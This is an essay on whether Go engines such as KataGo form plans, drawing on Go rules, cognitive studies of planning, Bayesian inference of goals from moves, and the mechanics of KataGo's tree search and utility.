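# Reading a Go engine's plan from its moves

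## The claim, and the Go a reader needs to follow it

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Besides looking for good moves, strong players try to infer an opponent's aims from the stones already played, and they adjust their own play accordingly. Since AlphaGo's victories in 2016, the strongest players have been computer programs, called engines, which now usually combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, claimed that reading intentions fails against an engine because it does not plan as people do. Attila Egri-Nagy works on mathematics at Akita International University, and Antti Törmänen belongs to the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese association of professional players.

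A plan in this sense is a goal on the board that a player intends to pursue over several future moves and tends to keep while circumstances allow. A reader needs to know a little Go to understand what it would mean for an engine to have a plan, or to seem to drop one.

### How the game works

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Black starts. Stones don't move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the lines, and adjacent stones of the same colour form a string that shares its liberties. A player captures a string by occupying its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board and keeps them as prisoners. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position, so the players can't recapture back and forth forever.

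The main object of Go is to surround territory, the empty area enclosed by a player's stones, and capture is usually a means to that end. The British Go Association's *How to Play* teaches beginners to count one point for each empty point of territory and one for each prisoner. In the leaflet's sample game, on a small 9 by 9 board, Black finishes with 15 points of territory and one prisoner, and White with 17 points of territory, so White wins by one point. A game ends when both players pass in succession or when one resigns.

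Much of the fighting concerns whether groups of stones live or die. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is alive because the opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone played in only one would have no liberties. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Often a single point decides the outcome, and the group lives only if its owner plays there first. Once the outcome is clear, both players tend to play elsewhere, because the attacker does not have to complete the capture; the players remove dead stones at the end of the game. This makes intentions harder to read, since an attacker who stops attacking may have either given up or already succeeded.

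Several such local situations are usually open at the same time, so each turn a player chooses where to play as well as how. Players use the Japanese word tenuki for ignoring the local situation and playing elsewhere. The opponent may then get two moves in a row in the place left behind, and a player who accepts this risk has judged some other part of the board to be worth more. A joseki is a studied sequence, usually in a corner, that players regard as fair to both sides. There are thousands of them, but they are fair only locally, so a strong player picks one to suit the stones on the rest of the board. Both players often know the sequence, so after its first moves they expect the rest, and an opponent will notice when somebody breaks off halfway.

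Two adjustments keep games even. Moving first is worth about seven points, so White receives compensation, called komi, which is commonly 6.5 points under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with up to nine handicap stones on the board, roughly one for each grade of difference. Professionals, who used to give such handicaps to amateurs, now receive them against engines. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews a commentator on the Go scene who describes professionals challenging the engine FineArt online with a two-stone head start.

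### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program used one network to select moves and another to evaluate positions, and how it learned first from human experts' games and then from games against itself. According to DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, the program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

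Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented a successor that started from random play and learned from self-play alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. This difference in training is useful for the question of plans because AlphaGo might have picked up traces of human planning from the human games it trained on, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained on none.

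DeepMind never released AlphaGo as software, but its publications were detailed enough for others to rebuild the method, as the volunteer project Leela Zero did early on. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen mainly used KataGo, an engine that David Wu began publishing in 2019. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) reports that KataGo overtook a strong earlier engine from Facebook after 19 days of self-play on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end, as well as the chance of winning. Its code is open, and volunteers have continued its training in public since November 2020. In August 2026 the project began to switch its self-play from the convolutional networks that Wu described to transformers, so a statement from 2020 about the inside of the engine may not hold for the current version.

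### What the 2020 paper claims

The claim appears in a discussion of cheating. Once anybody with a gaming computer could run a superhuman engine, players on online servers began to complain of opponents who secretly copied its moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wanted measures that would help an arbiter judge from the record of a single game, and they began with the signs experienced players already use to recognise a cheater. A person who enters every move into a program tends to take the same few seconds to reply, whether the move is easy or hard. Several moves in one game may go against human intuition. When the engine's estimated winning chance reaches about 98 per cent, the cheater's moves often give away points that no longer affect the result. The last sign on their list is headed "Seemingly inconsistent play".

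Under that heading, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen first describe how strong human players choose a move. The player judges the whole board, identifies the most important or valuable areas, makes a plan for developing the game, and chooses a move that furthers the plan. The player more or less repeats this on each move, adjusting for what the opponent is doing. Since the opponent works in much the same way, it is useful to infer the opponent's plan, and the two players end up in a wordless exchange. "Hand talk", a name for Go in East Asia, refers to this exchange.

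Suppose that Black chases a weak white group along the right side. Black's real aim may be to build up stones facing the bottom of the board, where Black hopes to make territory, rather than to kill the group. A White player who sees this can make the group safe at little loss and take the bottom first, and Black will see that and look for another plan. Each player is responding to a plan inferred from the other's moves.

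The authors add that an engine does not form plans in a similar way, so a person cannot have this kind of "higher-level discussion" with it. They write that its moves will constantly "seem to betray its plan", though "possibly only because the human player is unable to grasp it". The heading about inconsistency shows that "betray" here means "go against", not "reveal". The moves appear to go against the plan that a human opponent has read into the earlier ones.

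There are three separate assertions here:

1. Engines do not form plans as people do.
2. For that reason their moves look to people like betrayals of a plan.
3. No higher-level discussion on the board is possible between a person and an engine.

They call for different kinds of evidence. How an engine arrives at its moves can be studied by examining its search and its network. Whether the moves look inconsistent depends on the human reader, and could vary with the reader's strength and how much engine play they have studied. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that people have adopted many of the techniques engines use most, so what looked alien in 2016 may look ordinary a few years later. Whether a discussion is possible depends on both the engine and the person. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen conclude that it is impossible because the two plan differently, but this follows only if players must form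 their intentions in similar ways to respond to each other's. It might be enough that the engine's moves serve some goal long enough for a person to recognise it and act on it, whatever process produced the moves.

The qualification about the human reader comes at the end of a sentence but deserves more weight, because it leaves two situations open. The engine may have no plan, and the human opponent invents one to make sense of a few moves, only for the next move to contradict it. Or the engine may follow something like a plan that is too large or too unfamiliar for the opponent to see. The paper's wording fits both, since it denies only that engines plan "in a similar way as humans" and still refers to "its plan". The difference matters in practice because studying the moves harder won't uncover a plan that doesn't exist, but a stronger player or someone with a better tool might be able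 to read one that is merely difficult.

The authors also did not test this part of their list. When they examine games for cheating, they look at how the winning chance changes during the game, how many points a player's moves lose on average, and how closely the moves agree with KataGo's recommendations. None of these measures whether a series of moves seems to follow a plan. The apparent inconsistency is still an observation by experienced players, one of them a professional, meant to help spot suspicious opponents.

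### The argument from missing dialogue

In *The Game Is Not over Yet*, published later the same year, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) ask whether people could ever catch up with the engines. They count planning among the human advantages because it lets a player group moves that help to achieve the same goal. They say it is unclear whether a network contains any representation of plans. Its successive layers produce increasingly abstract descriptions of the stones, and what these descriptions stand for was still a research question. They think the descriptions are unlikely to correspond to plans, because top players report no experience of a "dialogue" when playing against engines.

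The same article describes OmegaGo, a hypothetical table that lists a perfect move for every legal position. It would play perfectly without any planning or reasoning, so strength alone does not prove that an engine plans. But the table would need about 10<sup>169</sup> megabytes, compared with about 90 for a Leela Zero network of the time. A real engine cannot store a separate answer for every position, so it must use a far more compact description of good play. The thought experiment does not show whether that description includes plans.

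That leaves the players' reports, which are testimony. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen do not name the players, cite a source for what they said or offer any measurement. Their reasoning also reverses that of the paper on cheating, where the absence of human-like plans explained why no discussion could arise. Here, the absence of dialogue is the evidence that plans are absent. This is not necessarily circular, because an observation can support the hypothesis that would explain it. The strength of that support depends on what else would explain the observation equally well, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had already supplied one alternative. If an engine had plans that people could not grasp, the players would also report no dialogue.

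Lee Sedol later gave a named report of the kind they had in mind. In a March 2024 interview with Google Korea, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said that Go players often speak of a game's rhythm and that AlphaGo had none. "It felt like hitting tennis against a wall," he said. He described the Go he had learned as an art in which two people create one masterpiece together. This is close to what Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call dialogue, and Lee was unusually well placed to notice its absence. But he also said that AlphaGo played so well that it created a sense of alienation, which suggests that its strength may account for some of the feeling. He was recalling five games from eight years earlier, against an early engine, and he had known throughout that his opponent was a machine.

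Other impressions were less bleak. On DeepMind's page, Lee says he thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. The American Go E-Journal reports that Fan Hui compared AlphaGo to Lee Changho, a champion famous for showing no emotion when he plays. Neither remark describes a dialogue, but Fan's comparison likens the engine's manner to a human opponent's, and a professional can presumably read the plans of an opponent who shows no emotion.

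These reports are good evidence of what playing an engine felt like to those players. They are much weaker evidence about what a network represents, since a player sees only the moves. Even the claim that the moves are unreadable would need a different test. Players who do not know whether they face a person or an engine would write down what they think the opponent intends, and someone would compare their guesses with the moves that follow.

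## How a plan is inferred from moves

A player can guess an opponent's plan only from the stones. The guess therefore depends heavily on what the player thinks a plan is and how they expect someone with a plan to move.

### What a plan is

In an influential account, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as the building blocks of plans. He argues that an intention is more than a desire because it commits the person who has it. Someone who would merely like to go to the seaside can keep weighing the idea, but once they intend to go on Saturday, they look up trains and turn down a lunch invitation for that day.

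In the chase along the right side, Black drives the weak white group upwards to gain territory at the bottom. Black's plan is partial, because Black has settled the direction of the attack but will choose the actual moves only after seeing White's replies. It is also stable, because Black reconsiders it only if something important happens, such as a large white invasion elsewhere. The plan also limits which moves Black considers. An attack from above might come closer to killing the group, but Black rules it out because it would drive White down into the area Black wants.

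Bratman explains these features by the limits of human thought. People have little time to deliberate and must coordinate today's actions with tomorrow's, so they benefit from settling some matters early and then treating them as settled. An agent that could reconsider everything at every move with little effort would have less reason to hold on to plans.

Psychologists and computer scientists often use "planning" to mean only look-ahead, which is working out likely future moves before choosing the present one. A player can look six moves ahead, choose a move and then discard the whole analysis. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen seem to mean a plan that lasts from one move to the next. But they also describe strong players as planning more or less anew on each turn, and their contrast with engines depends on how much of the old plan these players keep, which they do not say.

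### Hand talk

The name "hand talk" is *shǒu tán* in Chinese, *shudan* in Japanese and *sudam* in Korean. According to the entry *Shudan* on the Go teaching site Go Magic, the phrase appears in *A New Account of the Tales of the World*, a 5th-century Chinese work that attributes it to the Buddhist scholar Zhi Dun. Players rarely use the word in everyday conversation about the game, but it is still respected as a description of what a good game is like.

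In *Hand Conversation*, a column for the American Go Journal, William Cobb (1997) takes the metaphor seriously and asks what a conversation requires. He was trying to help players who get ahead and then lose through inattention. According to Cobb, people judge a lecture or an interview by the information they get from it, but participants in a conversation care about the exchange itself, and each hopes the other will say something relevant but unexpected. They also assume that every remark has a point, so if they can't see it, they suppose they have overlooked something.

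Looking for the purpose behind a strange move is sensible between players of similar strength. A good player's strange move usually has a purpose, and looking for it often reveals a threat in time. Against an engine, the same habit leads a person to keep looking for a human kind of purpose, whether or not there is one.

Cobb also thinks a conversation needs rough equality. If one participant knows far more about the topic, the exchange turns into a lecture, which he compares to a teaching game. If top players miss a "dialogue" with engines because of such a gap in strength, they would also miss it against a human as strong as the engine.

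### How people plan at the board

Most of the evidence on human planning in board games comes from chess. *Thought and choice in chess* (de Groot, 1978) reports experiments that Adriaan de Groot ran from 1938 to 1943, when he was a psychology student and an international chess player. He showed his subjects an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, while saying aloud everything they considered, including their plans. Two of the subjects, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, were world champions.

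De Groot found that the best players did not calculate further ahead than weaker ones, as he had expected them to. On one position he compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong players below master level. The deepest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 half-moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts, where a half-move is a single move by one side. Yet four of the grandmasters and none of the experts chose moves that would almost certainly have won. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters saw almost at once what the position was about and in which direction to search.

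The masters handled their plans differently. Euwe built his thinking around well-considered plans and kept to each one he accepted as long and as consistently as he could. Lodewijk Prins and de Groot himself, both of master strength, jumped frequently from one plan to another. De Groot declined to say which way was better, since the same habit may be lazy in one position and efficient in another. His records suggest that strong humans don't all plan the same way, but they cover only the thinking before a single move, so they cannot show whether a plan lasted into the next ten moves.

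Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players at four levels of skill. In this larger group, masters did search deeper on average than the weakest players, 5.0 half-moves against 2.9, though the longest lines did not differ reliably. Masters spent about 1.1 minutes on the opening phase of their thinking, in which a player sizes up the position and notes possible plans and threats, while the weakest group spent 4.2 minutes. Masters also examined the fewest first moves, 3.2 on average, compared with 6.5 for players two levels below them. Strong players thus narrow the choice quickly, which ought to help an opponent of similar strength anticipate them.

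People who think aloud may not report everything they consider. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates depth from the moves instead. The study used a game simple enough to model, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The model scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows. It then explores the most promising continuations first and drops those that look poor. It also misses some features at random, as a person might. The researchers fitted the model to each player's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the sequence of best moves, for both sides, that the fitted model found.

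Planning depth was estimated at four to six moves. It increased over five practice sessions in the laboratory and over the first 100 games of 1,000 people who played on their phones. Van Opheusden and colleagues add that the later moves in a planned sequence are much vaguer than the first few. They speculate that experts in chess and Go also benefit from knowing features of the position that a beginner would not notice.

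The study measured look-ahead. The model searches afresh on every turn and cannot store a goal from the turn before. In one test, 30 people who knew the game watched stretches of about nine moves and judged whether humans or the model had played them. They were right 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At least in this small game, a player with no lasting plan can pass for a human. Go gives a player far more to plan for, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that human-looking moves are weak evidence of a lasting plan.

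### Working backwards from the moves

A plan makes some moves likely and others unlikely, so an observer can use the moves to infer the plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) develops this idea as a theory of how people understand one another. It begins with a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing.

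Each explanation has a counterpart in Go. When Black stops attacking and plays on the far side of the board, Black may have made a poor move, given up the attack, or already achieved the attack's purpose.

The rule for weighing such explanations is Bayes' rule:

P(plan | moves) ∝ P(moves | plan) × P(plan)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gives a plan before seeing any moves. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a player with this plan would make these moves. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every plan under consideration and then scales the results to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each plan given the moves. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes how to do this one action at a time, by keeping a list of hypotheses with their probabilities, then updating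 each one and rescaling whenever the agent acts.

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. Baker and colleagues assume that people act more or less rationally, so that a move becomes more probable the better it serves the goal:

P(move | goal) ∝ exp(β × usefulness of the move for the goal)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks good moves. If β is large, the agent nearly always plays the most useful move, and if β is close to zero, the agent plays almost at random.

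To test the theory, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. A model in which the dot kept a single goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, and one that occasionally let the goal change had a correlation of 0.97.

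The gap between the two models came largely from cases like this one. The dot moves around a wall that has a hole in it. Viewers favour goal A, because the dot would have gone through the hole if it were heading for goal B. When the dot then turns towards B, they switch to B at once. The fixed-goal model still gives A the higher probability because of the earlier steps, whereas the other model treats the turn as a change of goal. The gap was larger, 0.57 against 0.95, when 16 people looked back over a complete path and judged the dot's goal at an earlier point.

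People seem to expect goals to last, while allowing that they sometimes change. The evidence for this is limited, because a crude rule that used only the latest step did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. The viewers also saw the possible goals labelled in the maze, whereas a Go player has to think of them first.

### A worked example

Suppose White considers three hypotheses about Black. Under A, Black is attacking the white group and will keep attacking it. Under B, Black is building up a side of the board and the group happens to be nearby. Under C, Black has no lasting plan and plays the best move on the whole board each turn.

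All the numbers in this example are invented. Facing a human opponent, White starts with probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. Black then plays three moves near the group. Their likelihoods are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 under A; 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 under B; and 0.3 each under C. Multiplying each starting probability by its three likelihoods gives 0.0675 for A, 0.00675 for B and 0.0027 for C. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives A a probability of about 88 per cent.

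Black's fourth move is in a distant corner. A player attacking or building a side would rarely choose it, so its likelihood is 0.02 under both A and B, but 0.30 under C. The table shows how White's beliefs change, first with the priors for a human opponent and then with priors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which might suit someone who knows the opponent is an engine.

| | Human: A | Human: B | Human: C | Engine: A | Engine: B | Engine: C |
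|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After move 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| After move 2 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 28% | 5% | 67% |
| After move 3 | 88% | 9% | 3.5% | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| After move 4 | 59% | 6% | 35% | 4% | 0.4% | 95% |

With the human priors, the fourth move lowers the probability of A from 88 to 59 per cent and raises that of C from 3.5 to 35 per cent. White had been nearly sure of an attack, but an attacker would play this move only one time in fifty, and a player feels such an unlikely move as a betrayal. White's probability for the move, averaged over all three hypotheses, was about 3 per cent. With the engine priors it would have been about 18 per cent, so the move would have been much less surprising.

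Even so, A remains the most likely plan after the fourth move. Another distant move with the same likelihoods lowers A to 10 per cent and raises C to 89 per cent.

The example leaves out the possibility that a player changes plans, which was important in the maze experiments. Suppose White allows a 10 per cent chance that Black, just before the fourth move, drops any plan and plays the best move on the whole board. With the human priors, the most likely explanation is now an attack that Black has abandoned, at 46 per cent. An attack still in progress gets 28 per cent, and a player who never had a lasting plan gets 19 per cent. So a person who reads an engine as if it were human will tend to see dropped plans, even if the engine had no plan. People often see real engine moves this way.

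Most of the 95 per cent in the last column comes from the priors, which made C eight times as probable as A before the moves were considered. The four moves together are only 2.7 times as probable under C as under A, so they add little support for the view that engines don't plan. Someone who begins by believing Egri-Nagy and Törmänen will still come away from such a game more convinced.

### Where the inference runs out

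Baker and colleagues call the task of inferring causes from behaviour ill-posed, meaning that the observations alone do not determine the answer. If two plans give the same probability to every move, their relative probability stays at its prior value however long the game goes on. This is common in Go because good moves often serve several purposes. In one game where they suspected cheating, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point to four white moves that matched KataGo's choice exactly, in areas where "a human player could think of many viable plans".

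A worse problem arises when the engine's plan is not among the hypotheses the observer has thought of. Bayes' rule only divides probability among those hypotheses, so a plan that no human has conceived has a prior of effectively zero, and no sequence of moves can raise its probability. The probability goes instead to whichever hypothesis is vague enough to fit anything, which here is C, and the observer can't tell such a plan from no plan at all.

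The likelihoods also depend on the observer. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people playing unfamiliar board games for the first time. A model that looked one step ahead matched these beginners' moves better than a model that searched about five steps deep. The researchers then asked 314 other people to watch such games and predict the next move. The viewers often spread their predictions over several reasonable-looking moves, while the deeper model sometimes put most of the probability on a few strong moves that a newcomer would find counter-intuitive. Beginners therefore expect the moves that beginners make, and if stronger players also expect moves typical of their own level, a professional's estimate of P(move | plan) will be good for other professionals but poor for an engine that sees further, even when the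 professional has guessed the plan correctly.

Hypothesis C, that the engine plays the best move on the whole board, has a similar practical drawback. It may describe a strong engine very well, but a person can't use it to predict anything without knowing what the best move is, and against a superhuman opponent they don't know.

Frequent replanning does not necessarily prevent an observer from inferring a plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for agents that plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. The method accurately recovered the agents' goals, even from attempts that failed or doubled back. But these agents kept their goals from one short plan to the next. An engine that recalculates every turn could be read in the same way, provided that something on the board stays worth pursuing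 across calculations.

OmegaGo, the imaginary table with a perfect move for every legal position, shows how little moves alone can establish about a player's plan. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen imagine building it by generating the whole tree of possible games, which covers about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, then working back from the final scores to find a move in each position that guarantees the best achievable result. The program then only has to look up moves. It carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so it has none of the commitment that Bratman describes.

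The table's games might still look purposeful. A weak white group stays weak for many turns, and if attacking it is right, the table will contain one attacking move after another. A human opponent would infer an attack and use that to predict the next moves quite well. But the impression could end suddenly, because in many positions several moves are equally good and the table needs to store only one. A person would choose the move that continues the attack, while the table may hold one in the far corner.

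The same article describes a second version of OmegaGo, a short program that stores no moves and searches every continuation to the end of the game before each move. If both versions used the same rule for breaking ties, they would play the same games, so an opponent could not tell from their moves which one looks ahead.

### Ascribing a plan because it predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as the same principle in reverse, inferring beliefs and desires from actions. For Dennett, if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour well, then the system has them, and there is no further question of whether they are real.

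His best-known illustration comes from computer chess. A programmer said that a rival program wanted to get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful, since an opponent could prepare for an early queen, but no line of the program stated that aim. The tendency emerged from many smaller rules.

By this standard, even OmegaGo might have plans, if an opponent could foresee its moves by ascribing plans to it. Many people will find it absurd to say that a list has plans. A defender of the standard can reply that the list's moves fit together because it came from a search for the best result, and that someone who refused to speak of an attack would miss a real pattern in its play. The disagreement is partly about the word "plan", but it also affects what would count as evidence that an engine has one.

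If a plan must be a lasting commitment, as Bratman holds, then game records can't settle whether engines form plans, because that depends on what happens inside them from one move to the next. Engines might have no such plans to infer from their moves.

On Dennett's view, the phrase "seem to betray its plan" describes a failed prediction. White assumed that Black was planning an attack but could no longer predict Black's moves that way, so White should look for a better description of Black's aims. The suggestion that people cannot grasp the engine's plan then means that some description not yet found would predict its moves better than the human reading did. People can check this claim by trying to find that description. If nobody ever does, the engine has at most the general aim of winning, which is too broad to help an opponent choose a reply.

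Egri-Nagy and Törmänen come close to this position at the end of *The Game Is Not over Yet*, where they urge the Go community to find new narratives for winning plans in what the engines produce, "no matter whether these plans are present in the AIs or not". Such a narrative can be useful without describing what happens inside the engine, but it still has to predict moves better than its rivals. In the invented game, the attack does so at first. The combined likelihood of the first three moves is 0.15 if the player is attacking and 0.027 if the player has no lasting plan. After the move in the far corner, these figures fall to 0.003 and 0.0081, so the attack now predicts the moves less well than no lasting plan does.

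## How a Go engine chooses a move

In the invented game, White could only guess whether Black was pursuing an attack or choosing the best move on the whole board each turn. KataGo's code and documentation are public, so nobody has to guess from its moves how it chooses them. KataGo is the same type of engine as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network estimates which moves are promising and who is ahead, and these estimates guide its search.

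*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) calls such a search "planning", meaning look-ahead. It describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that runs a search at every turn and picks its move from the result. Whether this also produces plans that last beyond one turn depends on what each search passes to the next.

### What goes into the network and what comes out

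The network that Wu described in 2020 receives 18 yes-or-no facts about each point of the board and ten numbers that describe the whole game, including komi and the version of the rules. The facts include whose stone is on the point, whether its string has one, two or three liberties, and whether the ko rule forbids a move there. Others concern ladders, chases where every move threatens to capture the string on the next turn.

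Five of the 18 facts mark where the last five moves were played, normally three by the opponent and two by the engine. If Black has been attacking for twenty moves, the network receives the resulting stones and the order of the last five moves, but no record of why any move was played. The recent moves can still affect its estimates. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has a setting that hides them when a person analyses a position, so that a strange sequence does not distort the predictions. The engine uses them by default in actual play.

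From this input the network calculates several estimates at once:

- The policy gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing.
- The value is the probability that the player to move will win.
- The score lead is the number of points by which that player should finish ahead, with a measure of how uncertain the number is.
- The ownership estimate gives each point of the board a number from 1, if the player to move will own it at the end, to −1, if the opponent will.

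According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo trains its policy to mimic the outcome of its own search, and its value to predict who wins the self-play game. The policy is therefore a quick guess at the result of a search.

The ownership estimate forecasts which areas KataGo will hold at the end of the game. KataGo does not use it to choose moves, so even an accurate estimate is not a plan. Another output predicts the opponent's next move, and KataGo does not choose moves with that either. Wu added both outputs because they speed up learning. When the network misjudges one corner and loses, the final ownership of each point gives a clue to where the mistake was, which the result alone would not.

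By November 2026 the strongest network in KataGo's public training run was one of the new transformers, although the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength. The project's updates for 2025 and 2026 list new networks, support for boards of up to 50 by 50 lines and various fixes, but no replacement for the search. The developers still rate networks by games with several hundred passes of the search per move.

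### One pass of the search

The search builds a tree of continuations from the current position. A single pass, or playout, has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search selects a move by a fixed rule, then a reply by the same rule, and so on until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The search adds this evaluation to the running average of every move along the path.

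The procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search after an older method. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain that engines before AlphaGo judged a position by playing many games from it to the end with random moves and counting the wins. In an engine like KataGo, the network's evaluation replaces the random games.

The selection rule gives each possible move a score, and the playout follows the move with the highest:

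score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the policy gives the move. The move has received n visits so far, and all moves from the same position have received N in total. The constant c sets how much the second term counts.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as n grows. A move with a high P therefore gets many early visits even if its results are ordinary, while a move with a low P needs a good average result to be visited often.

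Suppose the engine is playing Black and has been attacking a white group. The search has made 100 visits, c is 1.5, and Q is measured as a chance of winning. The figures are invented.

| Black's move | P | n | Q | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | 0.50 | 60 | 0.540 | 0.123 | 0.663 |
| Play elsewhere | 0.10 | 10 | 0.560 | 0.136 | 0.696 |
| A third move | 0.20 | 30 | 0.520 | 0.097 | 0.617 |

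For the attack, the second term is 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61, or 0.123. The example leaves out the other moves, each of which gets a small part of the remaining 0.20 of the policy's probability. Playing elsewhere has the highest score, so the next visit goes there, although the policy gave the attack five times as much probability.

If Black had to move now, it would continue the attack, because an engine of this type normally plays the most visited move. A high average based on ten visits could be a fluke, but a move gets a large share of the visits only if its average stays high.

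More visits can change which move the engine chooses. If the three averages stayed the same, the next four visits would go to playing elsewhere and the fifth would return to the attack. After 500 visits, the attack would have about 310 and playing elsewhere about 100. The two would be tied at about 4,400 visits, with nearly 2,000 each, and playing elsewhere would be ahead after 5,000. If the deeper search raised the average for playing elsewhere to 0.60, it would overtake the attack after only about 530 visits.

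The sample configuration file sets a limit of 500 visits per move. Black keeps attacking at that limit with unchanged averages, but plays on the other side of the board when the limit is 5,000, although the position, network and rule are the same. Black's fourth move in the previous section's game, in the distant corner, could have come about this way, with no attack to abandon.

### Variations on the rule

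Engines do not always play the most visited move. For his test games, Wu used a lower confidence bound to choose moves, which is each move's average evaluation minus a margin that is larger when the evaluations are few or vary widely. This method can choose a less visited move if its average is clearly better. In self-play, KataGo picks moves at random, with probabilities based on the visit counts, to give the training games more variety. Wu's test games also had some randomness in the first 20 turns. So when an engine picks one of two nearly equal moves, there may be no further reason for the choice.

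KataGo has also stopped treating c as a constant. It was 1.1 in Wu's paper, but the engine explored too little in long searches, so from version 1.3 KataGo increased c as the number of visits grew. Since 2021, according to KataGo's documentation of its methods, c has also depended on how much the evaluations vary. The search tries more alternatives when evaluations vary widely, because a move that looks worse at first then has a better chance of turning out well, and it concentrates on small differences between the leading moves when they hardly vary.

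According to the same documentation, KataGo's network now estimates its own likely error, and the search counts an uncertain evaluation as only a fraction of a playout. The estimated error is low in calm openings, rises when a fight breaks out and falls again once the fight is settled. KataGo's release notes *Graph Search and Other Improvements* (2022) describe a further change that lets the search recognise when different orders of moves lead to the same position, so that it examines the position once. These refinements don't give the search any goal beyond finding the move with the best prospects.

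### What counts as a good result

In the example, Q was a chance of winning. KataGo actually averages a utility that also includes the score. For a game that ends with a score difference of x points in the player's favour, Wu defines it as:

u(x) = u_win(x) + u_score(x)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is:

u_score(x) = c_score · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, 19 on a full-sized one, and c_score sets the weight of the score. Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 for the rest. The number x₀ is the score difference that the network predicts at the start of the search, so the formula measures gains and losses relative to that prediction.

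Suppose Black expects to win by 10 points and finds a way to win by 15. If the outcomes were certain, the extra five points would add about 0.066 to the utility. Going from a certain loss to a certain win adds 2, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. The five points are therefore worth about 3.3 percentage points. Twenty extra points, four times as many, are worth only about 10.3 percentage points because the arctangent curve flattens out. So KataGo will take a small risk for a likely gain in points but has little incentive to gamble for a huge one. In practice the score is uncertain, so the engine averages the score term over a range of possible scores.

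An engine that only maximises its chance of winning values a win by half a point as much as a win by 15 points. Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. The term rewards defending territory even when the win is nearly certain, which makes some of KataGo's moves easier to explain.

The utility has no term that rewards completing what earlier moves began. If an attack has gained five points by the next turn, the network's predicted lead rises, x₀ rises with it, and the new search counts only further gains. Twenty earlier attacking moves make a twenty-first worthwhile only through their effect on the position, though that effect may well be enough.

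### What carries over to the next turn

KataGo keeps part of its search from one turn to the next. After Black moves and White replies, the branch of the tree below those two moves is still valid, so KataGo can reuse it. The configuration file gives the example of a search of 200 positions, 50 of which remain valid after the opponent's reply. A limit of 200 visits includes those 50, so KataGo needs only 150 new ones, while a limit of 200 playouts counts only new work and produces a tree of 250. A user can also let KataGo search during the opponent's turn, though this option is off in the sample file.

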